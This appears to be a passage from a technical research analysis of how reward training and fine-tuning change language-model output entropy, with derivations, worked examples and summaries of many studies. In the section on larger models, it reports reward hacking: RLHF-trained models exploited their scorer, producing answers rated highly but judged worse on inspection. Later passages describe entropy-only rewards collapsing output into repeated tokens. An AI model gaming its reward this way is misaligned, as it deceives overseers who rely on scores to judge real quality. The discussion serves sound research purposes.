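When entropy was measured over the top 5,000 tokens instead of the top 100, it rose by about one nat per token for both versions of Llama and by almost nothing for the tuned Gemma. The base versions of Llama and Gemma appear to have about the same entropy with the top 100 tokens, but Llama's is clearly higher with the top 5,000. The 29% rise in the total entropy of Gemma's stories also shrank to 4%, with a standard error of 7 points.

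A low temperature can make different models look alike. At temperature 1, Yang and colleagues typically found a branching factor two to five times higher in base models than in aligned ones. At temperature 0.6, on science and mathematics questions, the branching factor of Llama 3.1 8B was 1.35 for the base version and 1.31 for the aligned one. The difference in tasks may explain part of the smaller gap, but Yang and colleagues warn that lower temperatures complicate the comparison.

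Researchers also need to specify which distribution they measured. A program can compute entropy from the model's original probabilities or from the adjusted probabilities used for sampling. At temperature 0.5, the Walden Pond choice has 1.75 bits of entropy under the original probabilities and 1.19 under the adjusted ones.

### The text the model is reading

A model's entropy also depends on the text used to measure it. Asvin G. and Lindsey measured the entropy of the tuned version of Llama 3.1 70B on its own chat replies and on ordinary web pages. The median was 0.02 nats per token on the replies and 1.74 on the web pages, so a researcher could call the same model almost deterministic or quite uncertain depending on the choice of text.

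This comparison changes several things at once, because the web pages had other authors, covered other kinds of material and lacked chat formatting markers. To isolate the effect of authorship, Asvin G. and Lindsey had five tuned models each answer the same 20 prompts and then read all five sets of answers in the same chat format. Every model had its lowest average entropy on its own answers, by 0.1 to 0.4 nats in models with about 70 billion parameters and by close to zero in models with about 2 billion. Authorship therefore probably explains only a small part of the difference between 0.02 and 1.74, although one comparison uses means and the other medians. It should matter even less for the storytelling students, which are far smaller and had no chat training.

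It can be tempting to score the same fixed set of stories at every checkpoint, since this holds the content constant. But the result answers a different question. For the model's own samples, the average at position $t$ is

$$\mathbb{E}_{y_{<t}\sim\pi}\big[H_\pi(Y_t \mid y_{<t})\big]$$

where $\pi$ is the policy, which supplies both the earlier text and the next-token distribution. With fixed stories, the earlier text comes from some other source $q$:

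$$\mathbb{E}_{y_{<t}\sim q}\big[H_\pi(Y_t \mid y_{<t})\big]$$

Only the average over the model's own samples adds up to its sequence entropy. The average over fixed stories measures how uncertain the model is in contexts it may no longer produce.

A model's sequence entropy can differ from the average entropy it gets when scoring old text. In the earlier model of two-word stories, only *dragons* left a choice of verb. Suppose reward training makes that model always begin with *kings*. It can now write only one story, so its sequence entropy is zero. But half of the old stories begin with *dragons*, and after that word the model still gives two verbs equal probability. Scoring the old stories would therefore give an average of 0.5 bits per story.

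The prompt also affects entropy. Asvin G. and Lindsey supplied the opening words "Haggis is" after a request to describe haggis, and again after a request to think of a food. The tuned Llama's continuation had higher entropy after the open-ended request, as it did for seven other topics. The base model showed the opposite pattern. Base models may not treat a prompt as a request. When Cheng and colleagues asked for a creative solution to a student's problem, the base Gemma continued the instructions with a note about partial credit. Part of an entropy difference between a base model and a tuned one can therefore come from the models doing different tasks.

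### Entropy from the text alone

Some estimators need no model at all. Mitchell (2026), in *No Model Required*, uses one that the mathematician Ioannis Kontoyiannis and colleagues published in 1998, which measures how much a text repeats itself. At each word $i$, it finds the shortest phrase starting there that has not occurred earlier in the text. With $\Lambda_i$ as the length of that phrase and $n$ as the number of words, the estimate in bits per word is

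$$\hat H_K = \frac{n \log_2 n}{\sum_{i=1}^{n} \Lambda_i}$$

In "the cat sat and the cat ran", the phrase lengths are 1, 1, 1, 1, 3, 2 and 1. The second "the" has length 3 because "the cat" has occurred before but "the cat ran" has not. The lengths sum to 10, so the estimate is 1.97 bits per word, compared with 2.81 for seven different words.

Mitchell first tested whether this measure agrees with entropy computed from a model's probabilities. For 197 documents by GPT-4o, the two measures rose together with a slope of 0.92, after allowing for differences between kinds of writing. For 80 documents by Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, the correlation was only 0.18 and not statistically significant. Llama's entropy varied by up to 7 bits between topics but very little within a topic, which Mitchell attributes to how familiar the model was with each subject. A model that comes to write more about familiar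 subjects during training could show lower entropy without repeating itself more.

Mitchell then fine-tuned Llama on its own writing six times in a row. In each round, the model wrote 80 documents and trained on 40 of them. Mitchell chose those 40 at random in one run, by highest model-based entropy in another and by highest text-only entropy in a third. By the second set of documents, the standard deviation of model-based entropy had dropped from 2.17 to 0.13, and from then on the averages for the three runs were nearly identical. After six rounds, the text-only estimates were 0.79 bits per word with random selection, 1.16 with the model-based filter and 1.43 with the text-only filter.

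The text-only filter had an obvious advantage on the measure it selected for. But its documents also had 42% more distinct three-word phrases than those from random selection, and this difference did not appear in the model-based averages. GPT-2, used as an outside scorer, ranked the three runs in the same order as the text-only measure, but the difference was not statistically significant. The choice of scorer therefore affects whether a researcher sees a difference.

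The text-only estimate for short stories could rise simply because the stories got longer. Every $\Lambda_i$ is at least 1, so the estimate for a story of $n$ words cannot exceed $\log_2 n$, which is 5.9 bits for 60 words and 6.3 for 80. Mitchell avoids this by using the first 1,500 words of each document. Many short stories could be joined end to end, but the estimate would then also depend on phrases that different stories share.

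### What an average can hide

In the writing of large assistant models, most of the entropy comes from a few tokens where the model has several plausible options. Almost every token in Llama 70B's own chat replies had an entropy below 1 nat, and the median was close to zero. Suppose that 90 tokens in a 100-token text have 0.02 nats each and the other ten have 2 nats each. The average is 0.218 nats, and those ten tokens account for 92% of the total. If training halves their entropy and raises the other 90 to 0.13 nats each, the average is 0.217 nats. The curve would look flat even though the model had lost half its uncertainty at the points where a story might change direction.

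The storytelling students had an entropy of roughly 4 to 5 per word, whichever unit was used, so their uncertainty was probably less concentrated. Still, plotting the whole distribution of token entropies would show where uncertainty has moved, which an average cannot.

High entropy at a single position can also be misleading. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Margin-Guided Token Credit for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, point out that a distribution with one clear favourite and a long tail of unlikely tokens can have high entropy even though no other token comes close. For example, if the favourite has a probability of 0.7 and one other token has the remaining 0.3, the entropy is 0.88 bits. If a thousand tokens share the 0.3 equally, the entropy rises to 3.87 bits, although each of them is far less likely than the favourite.

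To separate the two cases, Liu and colleagues use the difference between the two highest probabilities, which is 0.4 with the single rival and almost 0.7 with the thousand. In 4,000 artificial distributions, they found that most of those with a difference between 0.3 and 0.4 had entropies ranging from 1.5 to 4.8 nats. They did not test how common such tails are in real model outputs.

Entropy still measures a real difference here. At temperature 1, the model with the long tail writes an unlikely word 30% of the time, and those words may make its text strange or garbled. But reward training could remove the tail and cut the entropy sharply without changing the model's most likely word. A reader might see the result as fewer mistakes rather than a narrower range of stories.

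### Tokenisers

Different model families split words into tokens differently, which changes entropy per token even for identical writing. Suppose two models have the same distribution over stories, with an average length of 80 words and an entropy of 400 bits. One model uses an average of 100 tokens per story and the other uses 125. Their entropies per token are 4 and 3.2 bits, and their branching factors are 16 and about 9, but both have 5 bits per word.

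If the distribution over texts is the same, a tokeniser that splits text into fewer, longer tokens should give a larger branching factor, because by the chain rule the same total entropy is spread over fewer tokens. Yang and colleagues say that such a tokeniser tends to give a smaller one, but they are right that raw values from different model families are not comparable.

To account for differences between tokenisers, Yang and colleagues divide the base model's branching factor by the aligned model's within each family. This ratio still depends partly on the tokeniser, although they describe it as independent. If alignment lowers entropy from 5 bits per word to 3, the ratio is about 3.0 with the first tokeniser in the example and 2.4 with the second. They do advise reading differences between families as patterns rather than precise comparisons. Entropy per word largely avoids the problem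 if it is calculated by dividing the total entropy by the number of words.

### Services that show only the likeliest tokens

Researchers who use a commercial model over the internet usually cannot see its full probability distribution. *Certain but not Probable?* (2025) notes that OpenAI and DeepSeek provided probabilities for only the top 20 tokens at each step. *HALT* (2026), a study of detecting false statements, found that the top 20 tokens held between 95% and 99.7% of the probability across 12 models.

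Unseen tokens can hold a lot of entropy even when their total probability is small, if that probability is spread over many of them. The measured entropy therefore depends on how a researcher handles them. The earlier distribution, in which one token has a probability of 0.99 and a thousand others share 0.01, has a true entropy of 0.18 bits. *HALT* rescales the visible probabilities to sum to one, which would give 0.003 bits. *Learned Hallucination Detection in Black-Box LLMs using Token-level Entropy Production Rate* (2025) leaves out the unseen terms, which would give 0.018 bits. *Entropy Heat-Mapping* (2025) treats all unseen tokens as one, which would give 0.083 bits. This last method can never give more than the true entropy.

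*AdaKP* (2026) bounds the error from rescaling. If the visible tokens omit probability $\varepsilon$ and the vocabulary has $|V|$ tokens, the rescaled entropy falls short of the true value by at most $H_2(\varepsilon) + \varepsilon \log |V|$, where $H_2(\varepsilon)$ is the entropy of a choice with probabilities $\varepsilon$ and $1-\varepsilon$. With 5% missing and a vocabulary of 150,000, the bound is about 0.8 nats per token. This worst-case error is larger than many differences researchers want to detect.

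*Entropy-Adaptive Fine-Tuning* (2026) found a correlation of 0.999 between entropy from the top 20 tokens and entropy from the whole vocabulary. In *Entropy Sentinel* (2026), using only the top 20 tokens barely changed how well one small model's entropy predicted whether its answers were correct. These results support using the top 20 to rank tokens or answers. They give less support for comparing averages, because a correlation stays high even if every value is too low by the same amount.

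The extra nat in Llama's stories beyond the top 100 tokens suggests that storytelling is also a harder case than question answering. Higher temperatures make it harder still. Mitchell, who also relied on the top 20 tokens, left out temperatures above 1 because too many sampled tokens fell outside that list.

### When two measurements are comparable

Two entropy figures are comparable if they share the conditions below. Most of these conditions stay the same within a single run of the storytelling experiment, so a run's entropy curve is more trustworthy than a comparison between unrelated models.

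| Condition | Within one storytelling run |
|---|---|
| Same prompt, formatting and opening words | Yes |
| Same source of text, either new samples or a fixed set | Most likely new samples throughout |
| Same temperature and truncation | Yes: temperature 1, no truncation |
| Same tokeniser | Yes, though the number of tokens per word can change |
| Same share of the vocabulary | Probably; the team had full access to the model |
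| Same estimator, unit and way of averaging | Probably, but the paper doesn't describe them |
| Same lengths and positions | No: the stories grew longer |

Researchers can control for length by comparing entropy over the same token positions. Yang and colleagues did this for models trained to reason at length, whose low branching factor might have come only from their longer outputs. The reasoning models had a lower branching factor than the direct-answer models at every matched length, even near the start, so length alone did not explain the difference. For the storytelling models, one could compare the first 30 tokens of each story across training. Later positions are harder to interpret because only longer stories reach them, and training changes which stories those are.

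## Which way should reward training move entropy?

Reward training can raise or lower entropy, depending on which texts earn the reward. Entropy falls immediately if the reward favours text to which the model already assigns high probability. It can rise at first if the reward favours unlikely text, though it tends to fall again as training continues. In experiments, entropy falls much more often than it rises, but part of the fall that people attribute to reward training comes from an earlier stage, in which developers train the model to imitate example replies.

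### The policy that reward training aims for

The KL-penalised objective is the average reward minus $\beta$ times the divergence from the reference model. One policy maximises it. To find that policy, *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) sets the derivative with respect to each output's probability to zero, under the constraint that the probabilities sum to one:

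$$r(y) - \beta\left(\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)} + 1\right) + c = 0$$

Here $c$ is the same for every output. Solving for $\pi(y)$, and writing $\lambda$ for $1/\beta$, gives

$$\pi_\lambda(y) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{\lambda r(y)}}{Z_\lambda}$$

where $Z_\lambda$ rescales the probabilities so that they sum to one. The ideal policy starts from the reference model's probabilities and multiplies each by a factor that grows exponentially with the reward. If $\lambda$ is zero, nothing changes. A weaker penalty means a larger $\lambda$ and a stronger tilt towards the reward. Two outputs with the same reward keep the same odds relative to each other, however strong the tilt. Dymetman (2026), in *Exponential families from a single KL identity*, proves that this optimum is unique, and that no other policy with the same average reward stays as close to the reference model.

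The entropy of the ideal policy follows from its formula. The surprisal of an output is $-\log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y) - \lambda r(y) + \log Z_\lambda$, so the average is

$$H(\lambda) = -\mathbb{E}_\lambda[\log \pi_{\text{ref}}] - \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_\lambda[r] + \log Z_\lambda$$

A slightly larger $\lambda$ gives more weight to outputs with above-average rewards. The average of any quantity therefore changes at a rate equal to its covariance with the reward. The derivative of $\log Z_\lambda$ is the average reward, which cancels against part of the middle term and leaves

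$$\frac{dH}{d\lambda} = -\mathrm{Cov}_\lambda(\log \pi_{\text{ref}},\, r) - \lambda\,\mathrm{Var}_\lambda(r)$$

If outputs that are likely under the reference model tend to get higher rewards, the covariance is positive and entropy falls from the start. If unlikely outputs tend to get higher rewards, the covariance is negative and pushes entropy up. The variance term can only push entropy down. It is zero at the start, when $\lambda$ is zero, and matters more as the tilt grows, as long as the policy's outputs still differ in reward.

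If the reference model gave every output the same probability, the covariance would be zero and reward training could only lower entropy. Pretrained language models are far from uniform, so entropy could also rise. Even an extremely strong tilt need not reduce entropy to zero. The ideal policy ends up producing only the outputs with the highest reward, in the same relative proportions as the reference model. If a million different stories all get full marks, the ideal policy still produces all of them.

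### An example with three outputs

Suppose the reference model can write only three outputs, A, B and C, with probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Its entropy is 0.898 nats. A scorer gives one output a reward of 1 and the other two a reward of 0, so training multiplies the rewarded output's weight by $e^\lambda$.

| Rewarded output | $e^\lambda$ | Probabilities of A, B, C | Entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
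| None | 1 | 0.600, 0.300, 0.100 | 0.898 |
| C (rarest) | 3 | 0.500, 0.250, 0.250 | 1.040 |
| C (rarest) | 15 | 0.250, 0.125, 0.625 | 0.900 |
| C (rarest) | 27 | 0.167, 0.083, 0.750 | 0.721 |
| A (commonest) | 3 | 0.818, 0.136, 0.045 | 0.576 |

Rewarding A lowers entropy straight away. Rewarding C first evens out the three probabilities, which raises entropy, and then makes C dominant, which lowers it.

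At $e^\lambda = 15$, the entropy is within 0.002 nats of where it started. By then the model writes C 62.5% of the time instead of 10%, and its average reward has risen more than sixfold. Someone who compared only the start and end of training would miss the entropy peak of 1.061 nats in between, so it helps to plot the whole run.

*On the Entropy Dynamics in Reinforcement Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) gives a test for which way entropy moves at first when training rewards a single option. Entropy rises if the option's probability is below $e^{-H}$ and falls if it is above. In the example, $e^{-0.898}$ is 0.407, so rewarding B or C raises entropy and rewarding A lowers it. The threshold is one divided by the effective number of options, which is 2.45 here. An option below the threshold can gain some probability before it dominates.

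The storytelling reward probably pushed entropy in both directions. Any one long story is improbable, so the length bonus should have raised sequence entropy. The readability score penalises garbled text, which often contains unlikely words, so it should have lowered sequence entropy. The effect of the creativity score is harder to guess. A flat curve could come from opposing effects that cancelled out rather than from a reward that had no effect on entropy.

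### The same rule during training

An algorithm such as PPO does not jump to the ideal policy. It takes many small steps from wherever the policy currently is. The derivative above has a simpler form that suits this case. Since $\log \pi_\lambda$ equals $\log \pi_{\text{ref}} + \lambda r$ minus a constant, the covariance and variance terms combine:

$$\frac{dH}{d\lambda} = -\mathrm{Cov}_\lambda(\log \pi_\lambda,\, r)$$

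Entropy falls whenever the current policy's more likely outputs receive higher rewards than its less likely ones. Training makes high-reward outputs more likely, so the covariance between likelihood and reward tends to become positive even if it starts out negative. A reward that measures the model's confidence would make it positive from the start.

Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025) derived a similar rule for single token choices in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*. Their rule replaces the reward with the advantage, which is how much better an output did than expected. Entropy falls when a likely token leads to a good result or an unlikely one to a bad result, because both strengthen the model's existing preferences. It rises when an unlikely token leads to a good result or a likely one to a bad result. In training on reasoning problems, they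 found that the covariance was positive most of the time, which explains the steady fall in entropy they observed.

*Entropy Polarity in Reinforcement Fine-Tuning* (2026) splits each update's effect on entropy into the advantage and a number that depends only on the token and the model's probabilities. To a first approximation, punishing a token therefore moves entropy in the opposite direction from rewarding it.

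Derivations like these simplify how a neural network learns. *Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR* (2025) states the assumption that each token in each context has its own adjustable score, so an update in one context doesn't affect any other. In a real model, all contexts share the same parameters. The approximation still works well in at least one set of experiments. *Not All Entropy Is Equal* (2026) compared 44 pairs of successive checkpoints from 11 training runs on tasks with checkable answers. The covariance predicted the direction of the entropy change in 42 of the pairs, and the median error in the size of the change was 12.7%.

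### Does a higher score cost entropy?

Cui and colleagues also fitted a curve that relates a model's test score $R$ to its entropy:

$$R = -a\,e^{H} + b$$

The curve is linear in $e^{H}$, the branching factor. The score rises by $a$ points each time the effective number of next tokens falls by one, and it reaches its ceiling of $b - a$ when the model has only one choice left. The fit covers 11 models from four families and three training algorithms, all without a KL penalty. After 200 steps, about a twelfth of the training, the models had lost 73% of their entropy and made 76% of their eventual gains. Cui and colleagues could use the first 36 steps of a run to predict the scores of the next 200 with an error of about one percent. They conclude that models trade entropy for performance.

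The curve describes runs in which nobody tried to control entropy, so a model whose scores rise while its entropy stays flat does not necessarily contradict it. Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, trained one 7-billion-parameter mathematics model in many ways on the same kind of problem. In one run they added a bonus for entropy whenever it dropped below its starting level. In another, called Clip-Higher, they relaxed the limit on how much a single update may raise a token's probability, which mostly helps rare tokens. In separate runs, they trained only on tokens with advantages of zero or more, and only on tokens with advantages of zero or less.

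| Training method | Entropy (per token) | Average score on five mathematics tests (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.37 | 20.4 |
| Standard GRPO, four updates per batch | 0.018 | 45.0 |
| Entropy bonus to hold the starting level | 0.31 | 45.4 |
| Clip-Higher | 0.54 | 44.0 |
| Advantages of zero or more only | 0.015 | 42.3 |
| Advantages of zero or less only | 0.88 | 42.7 |

All five methods more than doubled the score, but their final entropies differ by up to a factor of 60. The last two rows fit the covariance account. A model samples likely tokens most often, so rewarding its samples concentrates its probabilities, while penalizing them spreads the probabilities out.

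Cui and colleagues found similar evidence when they tested their own remedy, a KL penalty applied only to the tokens with the highest covariance. verl's *Recipe* (2025), the project's page in a training library's documentation, reports that when entropy in the standard run levelled off, entropy with the penalty was still more than ten times higher. The average score was also higher, by 2.0 points for a 7-billion-parameter model and 6.4 for a 32-billion-parameter one. The curve therefore describes well what standard training does to these models, but higher scores do not require lower entropy.

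This makes it quite believable that the storytelling experiment produced a real improvement at constant entropy. It also makes entropy a weaker explanation for a gain. Entropy depends partly on settings, such as the limit on each update, that have nothing to do with whether the text is better. When Jin and colleagues raised the upper limit from 0.2 to 0.28, entropy rose instead of collapsing, and the average score barely changed.

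### What a divergence of 6 nats allowed

The KL penalty, which Cui and colleagues left out of their main runs, certainly mattered in the storytelling experiment. It held the divergence at about 6, probably in nats per story. Hugging Face lists 6.0 as the default target of its adaptive penalty, in the documentation for a slightly later version of the library than the storytelling experiment used. The plateau is therefore probably a default value, and is weak evidence of how far good storytelling is from ordinary text.

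The trained model's entropy equals its cross-entropy to the reference model minus its divergence from that model. The cross-entropy is the average surprisal of the trained model's stories under the pretrained student. If training leaves the cross-entropy unchanged, a divergence of 6 nats per story lowers entropy by exactly 6 nats per story, or 0.1 nats per word for 60-word stories.

But the cross-entropy can change as well, and a small divergence can change it a lot. Mayer Martins and colleagues do not calculate this, but a toy model gives a sense of the scale. In it, a student writes 60-word stories and draws each word independently. Half the time it picks one of 4 common words, and half the time one of 400 rarer words, with equal probability within each group. Its entropy is 4.38 nats per word. Each change in the table below produces a divergence of about 6 nats per story.

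| Change after training | Entropy (nats per word) |
|---|---|
| None | 4.38 |
| 72% of words come from the common group | 3.27 |
| 72% of words come from the rarer group | 5.29 |
| Groups stay equal, but half the words in each group now get 72% of its uses | 4.28 |

If the teacher's preferences had little to do with how common words are, the student's entropy could have changed by only about 0.1 nats per word within the budget, so we would expect a flat curve. But if the student had used the same budget to move towards common words, its entropy could have fallen by 1.1 nats per word, which would have been obvious on a plot whose axis is marked at 4 and 5. The flat curve is therefore good evidence against a wholesale move to common words, but much weaker evidence about subtler changes.

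If entropy per word stayed level or rose slightly, and the divergence was above zero, the identity implies that the cross-entropy per word rose. The pretrained student would then have predicted the new stories slightly less well, per word, than its own. This assumes that the plotted values are entropies per word.

A divergence of 6 nats does not set a strict limit on entropy. Suppose the pretrained student produces one particular story with probability $e^{-6}$, or about once in 403 attempts. A policy that always produces this story has a divergence of 6 nats from the pretrained student and an entropy of zero. A 90-token story is unlikely to have such a high probability, since the pretrained student would have to give each token an average probability of about 0.94. Very short outputs could be that likely, but the teacher gives them zeros.

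A collapse in plot variety is more plausible. If one in 403 of the pretrained student's stories ends with a dragon keeping a shop, the trained student could end every story that way using the same 6 nats. If those stories were otherwise as varied as the rest, entropy would fall by only 0.1 nats per word.

The student can also write longer stories without moving far from its pretrained distribution. If half of the pretrained student's stories have 40 words and half have 80, writing only the long ones gives a KL divergence of 0.69 nats. The student could therefore learn to write longer stories and still have most of the allowed divergence left for other changes.

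*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that maximising average reward itself pushes a policy towards a few outcomes, and that the KL penalty only resists this push and needs careful tuning. It proposes instead dividing each outcome's reward by the outcome's probability, so that rare successes count for more. If the paper is right, a flat entropy curve may reflect the strength of the penalty as much as the effect of the reward.

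### What happens in larger models

Larger models usually end up with much lower entropy than their base versions. Yang and colleagues found that the branching factor typically drops two- to fivefold, but the drop can be much larger at the start of a reply, from 12 to 1.2. On every task, including story writing, alignment (their term for all training after pretraining) had a far larger effect than model size, model generation or the amount of detail in the prompt.

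To find out how alignment does this, Yang and colleagues had the base version of Llama-3-70B write replies, but let a smaller aligned model supply one word whenever the base model's most likely next word had a low probability. The smaller model stepped in mostly early in the reply, and the branching factor dropped quickly. The researchers conclude that base models can already continue text in narrow, predictable ways, and that alignment mainly steers them into doing so with stock openings such as "Sure".

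This fits the formula for the ideal policy, which can only reweight what the reference model already writes. But the experiment inserted words where the base model was least certain, so part of the drop may come from removing those choices rather than from the effect of the inserted words on later text.

Entropy also tends to fall when it is measured during reward training. In *Exploring Data Scaling Trends and Effects in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Shen, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained models of about 25 and 150 billion parameters at ByteDance on prompts that included mathematics, coding and creative writing. They report that response entropy declined continuously, which they interpret as a loss of diversity. The models also learned to exploit the scorer. On about 90% of newly collected prompts, the model's answer scored higher than a strong reference answer, but manual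 inspection showed that many of those answers were worse. Entropy therefore fell as reward rose, although much of that reward did not reflect better answers.

### Reward training or supervised fine-tuning?

Comparing a base model with a finished assistant cannot show what reward training did, because most assistants first go through supervised fine-tuning, where they learn to predict example replies that people or other models wrote. If these examples are more uniform than ordinary web text, the model's entropy should fall to match theirs without any reward.

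A 2022 dispute shows how easily people confuse the two. Conjecture's *Mysteries of mode collapse*, whose original title attributed the problem to reinforcement learning from human feedback, described how OpenAI's text-davinci-002 had become repetitive. Asked "Are bugs real?" at temperature 1, the model gave nearly the same answer every time, often with more than 99% probability on a single token. Asked for a random whole number up to 100, it strongly favoured 97, while the older base model davinci spread its choices fairly evenly.

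The change went beyond the effect of a lower temperature, which sharpens a model's existing preferences without reordering them. According to *Mysteries of mode collapse*, the numbers text-davinci-002 rated most likely seemed unrelated to how davinci ranked them. Raising the temperature to 1.4 made little difference, and at 1.9 the text soon turned into nonsense.

The author then learned from several sources that OpenAI had not trained this model with reinforcement learning from human feedback, and added a prominent correction. OpenAI later described its method as supervised fine-tuning on human-written examples and highly rated model outputs. The model's successor, text-davinci-003, which OpenAI did train with PPO, did not show the same preference for 97 on that prompt. In the correction, the author still held that reward training can cause collapse too. One example is a summarising model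 that OpenAI had trained too hard against its reward, which wrote every summary to the same template, with recurring misspellings.

Yang and colleagues separated the effects of the training stages for a few models whose developers had released intermediate versions, measuring the branching factor on a story-writing task. In one set of models, it was 4.05 before any fine-tuning, 2.35 after supervised fine-tuning and 2.17 after PPO. Supervised fine-tuning therefore reduced entropy by about 0.54 nats per token, and PPO by only 0.08. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which learns from pairs of better and worse replies and has the same ideal policy as KL-penalised reward training, had almost the same effect as PPO. Repeated rounds of DPO on fresh outputs preserved more variety.

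The split varies by model. For the 7-billion-parameter version of OLMo-2, an open model family, supervised fine-tuning cut the branching factor by 42.3% and DPO cut it by 20.5%. For the 13-billion-parameter version, the cuts were 14.9% and 25.6%. Yang and colleagues attribute such differences to training recipes and model size, and do not rank the methods in general.

The storytelling students went directly from pretraining to PPO, skipping supervised fine-tuning, which caused most of the entropy drop in the released set of models. PPO changed entropy by only 0.08 nats per token in that set, so the students' flat curve is less surprising than the two- to fivefold drop in finished assistants would suggest. But that PPO run started from a model that supervised fine-tuning had already narrowed, whereas the students still had all their pretrained entropy to lose.

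## Can reward rise just because text becomes more predictable?

If a model's more likely outputs tend to score higher than its less likely ones, making the model more predictable raises its average reward, even if it learns nothing else about what scores well. Researchers have raised mathematics scores by rewarding low entropy alone, though similar training can also ruin a model. When entropy falls and reward rises, researchers should therefore check how much of the gain they can get from the model from before this training, by sampling at a lower temperature or keeping the best of several outputs.

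### Why sharpening can raise the average

Sharpening moves probability towards outputs the model already favoured. Mathematically, the simplest way to do this is to raise the probability of every whole output to a power $\alpha$ greater than 1 and rescale:

$$\pi_\alpha(y) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)^{\alpha}}{\sum_{y'} \pi_{\text{ref}}(y')^{\alpha}}$$

Researchers call this the power distribution. Suppose a model gives the right answer to a question 40% of the time and each of three wrong answers 20% of the time. With $\alpha = 2$, the right answer's share rises to 57%, and with $\alpha = 4$ it rises to 84%. But if the 40% answer is wrong and the right one has 20%, the same sharpening cuts the right answer's share to 14% and then to 5%. The covariance rule for reward training implies that average reward rises with $\alpha$ as long as an output's log-probability and reward have positive covariance.

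*Self-Improvement in Language Models* (2024) uses the term "sharpening mechanism" for the favourable case, in which the responses a model is most certain of are also its best. This is not guaranteed, but earlier successes in training models on their own judgments suggest that it often holds.

Reward training can produce exactly this distribution. Talwar, Nemeth and Moss (2026), in *A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test-Time Sharpening LLMs*, use the reference model's own log-probability as the reward. In the formula for the ideal policy, $e^{\lambda \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}$ equals $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)^{\lambda}$, so the policy is the power distribution with $\alpha = 1 + \lambda$. *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (2026) derives the same link. Few developers would choose this reward for a writing model, but a scorer that marks down garbled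 text may approximate it if the model is weak.

### Rewarding low entropy and nothing else

Prabhudesai, Chen and colleagues (2025) ran the most direct test in *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning*. Their reward is the negative of the average entropy per token in the model's response, so it doesn't use correct answers. They used GRPO to train six instruction-tuned models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, separately on each of five question sets: school mathematics (GSM8K), three sets of competition problems (MATH500, AMC and AIME) and graduate-level science (GPQA). Except on GSM8K, the models trained on the test questions themselves, without the answers.

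Scores rose in all 30 combinations of model and test. Part of the gain could have come from learning the answer format that the marking program accepts, so the researchers also trained models with a reward for correct format alone. The entropy reward did better in 25 of the 30 comparisons. They also tried a random reward of 0 or 1 on one model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

| Reward for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | GSM8K | MATH500 | AMC | AIME | GPQA | Average (%) |
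|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 90.6 | 76.2 | 42.3 | 11.0 | 31.1 | 50.2 |
| Random | 91.0 | 77.4 | 45.9 | 15.6 | 34.2 | 52.8 |
| Correct format | 91.3 | 77.4 | 45.8 | 15.6 | 33.8 | 52.8 |
| Low entropy | 91.1 | 82.3 | 51.8 | 27.0 | 36.5 | 57.7 |

The entropy reward added 7.5 points on average, but the random reward added 2.6, about a third as much. Nearly half of the remaining advantage comes from AIME, which has only 30 problems. The effect is still clear on MATH500, where the entropy reward added 6.1 points and the random reward added 1.2.

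Sharpening is a simpler explanation for the gains than the one Prabhudesai and colleagues give, which is that their models learn to reason through difficult problems. When they instead rewarded the model for agreeing with its own most common answer, the average was 55.9%, not far below the average with the entropy reward. They also found that confidence predicted accuracy best in the last few tokens, where the model states its answer, and hardly at all in the early ones. A story has no final answer for the model to be confident about, so these gains may not carry over to storytelling.

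### When low entropy ruins the text

A model can earn a high reward for low entropy with useless responses. Prabhudesai and colleagues use the average entropy per token, so a model could score almost perfectly by repeating a token it is nearly certain of. If the reward used the total entropy of the response instead, the best strategy would be to write nothing.

In *Diagnosing Unsupervised RL for Compressing Mathematical Reasoning*, Zhang, Cheng and Chu (2026) trained four models with a reward for low total entropy. They used no KL penalty and limited each response to about 4,000 tokens. Accuracy typically rose for a while and then collapsed. Models that started out better at mathematics generally went longer without collapsing.

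Much of the temporary gain came from the model finishing more of its responses within the token limit. At the start, 98.3% of Qwen3-8B's responses to the 2024 AIME problems hit the limit. At the model's peak, 58.8% did, and accuracy had risen from 1.3% to 34.2%. On the 2026 problems, the untrained model scored 63.3% with a limit of about 32,000 tokens and 9.2% with the shorter limit. The entropy-trained model scored 34.2% with the shorter limit, so training recovered a little under half of the accuracy lost by shortening it.

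Zhang and colleagues also tested a reward for short responses, then shuffled the rewards so that they no longer matched the responses that had earned them. Accuracy still rose briefly before collapsing, so what the reward measures can't fully explain the early gain. The researchers needed the correct answers to find the peak, and someone who watched only the reward would have no obvious reason to stop training there.

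The collapse is easier to see in ordinary prose. In *Noise-Space Reward Alignment for Few-Step Generative Models*, Shin, Yun and colleagues (2026) trained a text generator that produces 1,024 tokens together in four passes instead of one at a time. The reward was the probability that a classifier gave to the statement "This text is about science." They compared two methods that adjust the generator directly, Flow-GRPO and FAV-B, with their own, which leaves the generator unchanged and trains a small model to choose the noise the generator starts from.

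| Science topic | Reward | Perplexity under GPT-2 Large | Entropy of token frequencies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained generator | 0.13 | 42.2 | 5.11 |
| Flow-GRPO | 0.59 | 2.5 | 0.33 |
| FAV-B | 0.47 | 1.5 | 0.18 |
| Trained starting noise | 0.94 | 47.5 | 5.14 |

Low perplexity under an outside model came from repetition here, although it can also be a sign of fluent text. Late in training, one Flow-GRPO sample consisted of 1,024 full stops. Another, from a run on politics, repeated the word "Pour". The classifier still gave the two directly trained generators higher average scores than the original, but their results varied widely between runs.

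The last row shows that this reward didn't require predictable text, since the method with the highest reward left perplexity and entropy close to their starting values. Keeping the best of 64 samples from the untrained generator gave a reward of 0.96, slightly higher than any training method achieved.

Neither measure in the table is the generator's own uncertainty as it writes. But a model that writes one token at a time and could only repeat full stops would also have an entropy per word near zero, so the storytelling study's flat curve is good evidence against this kind of collapse.

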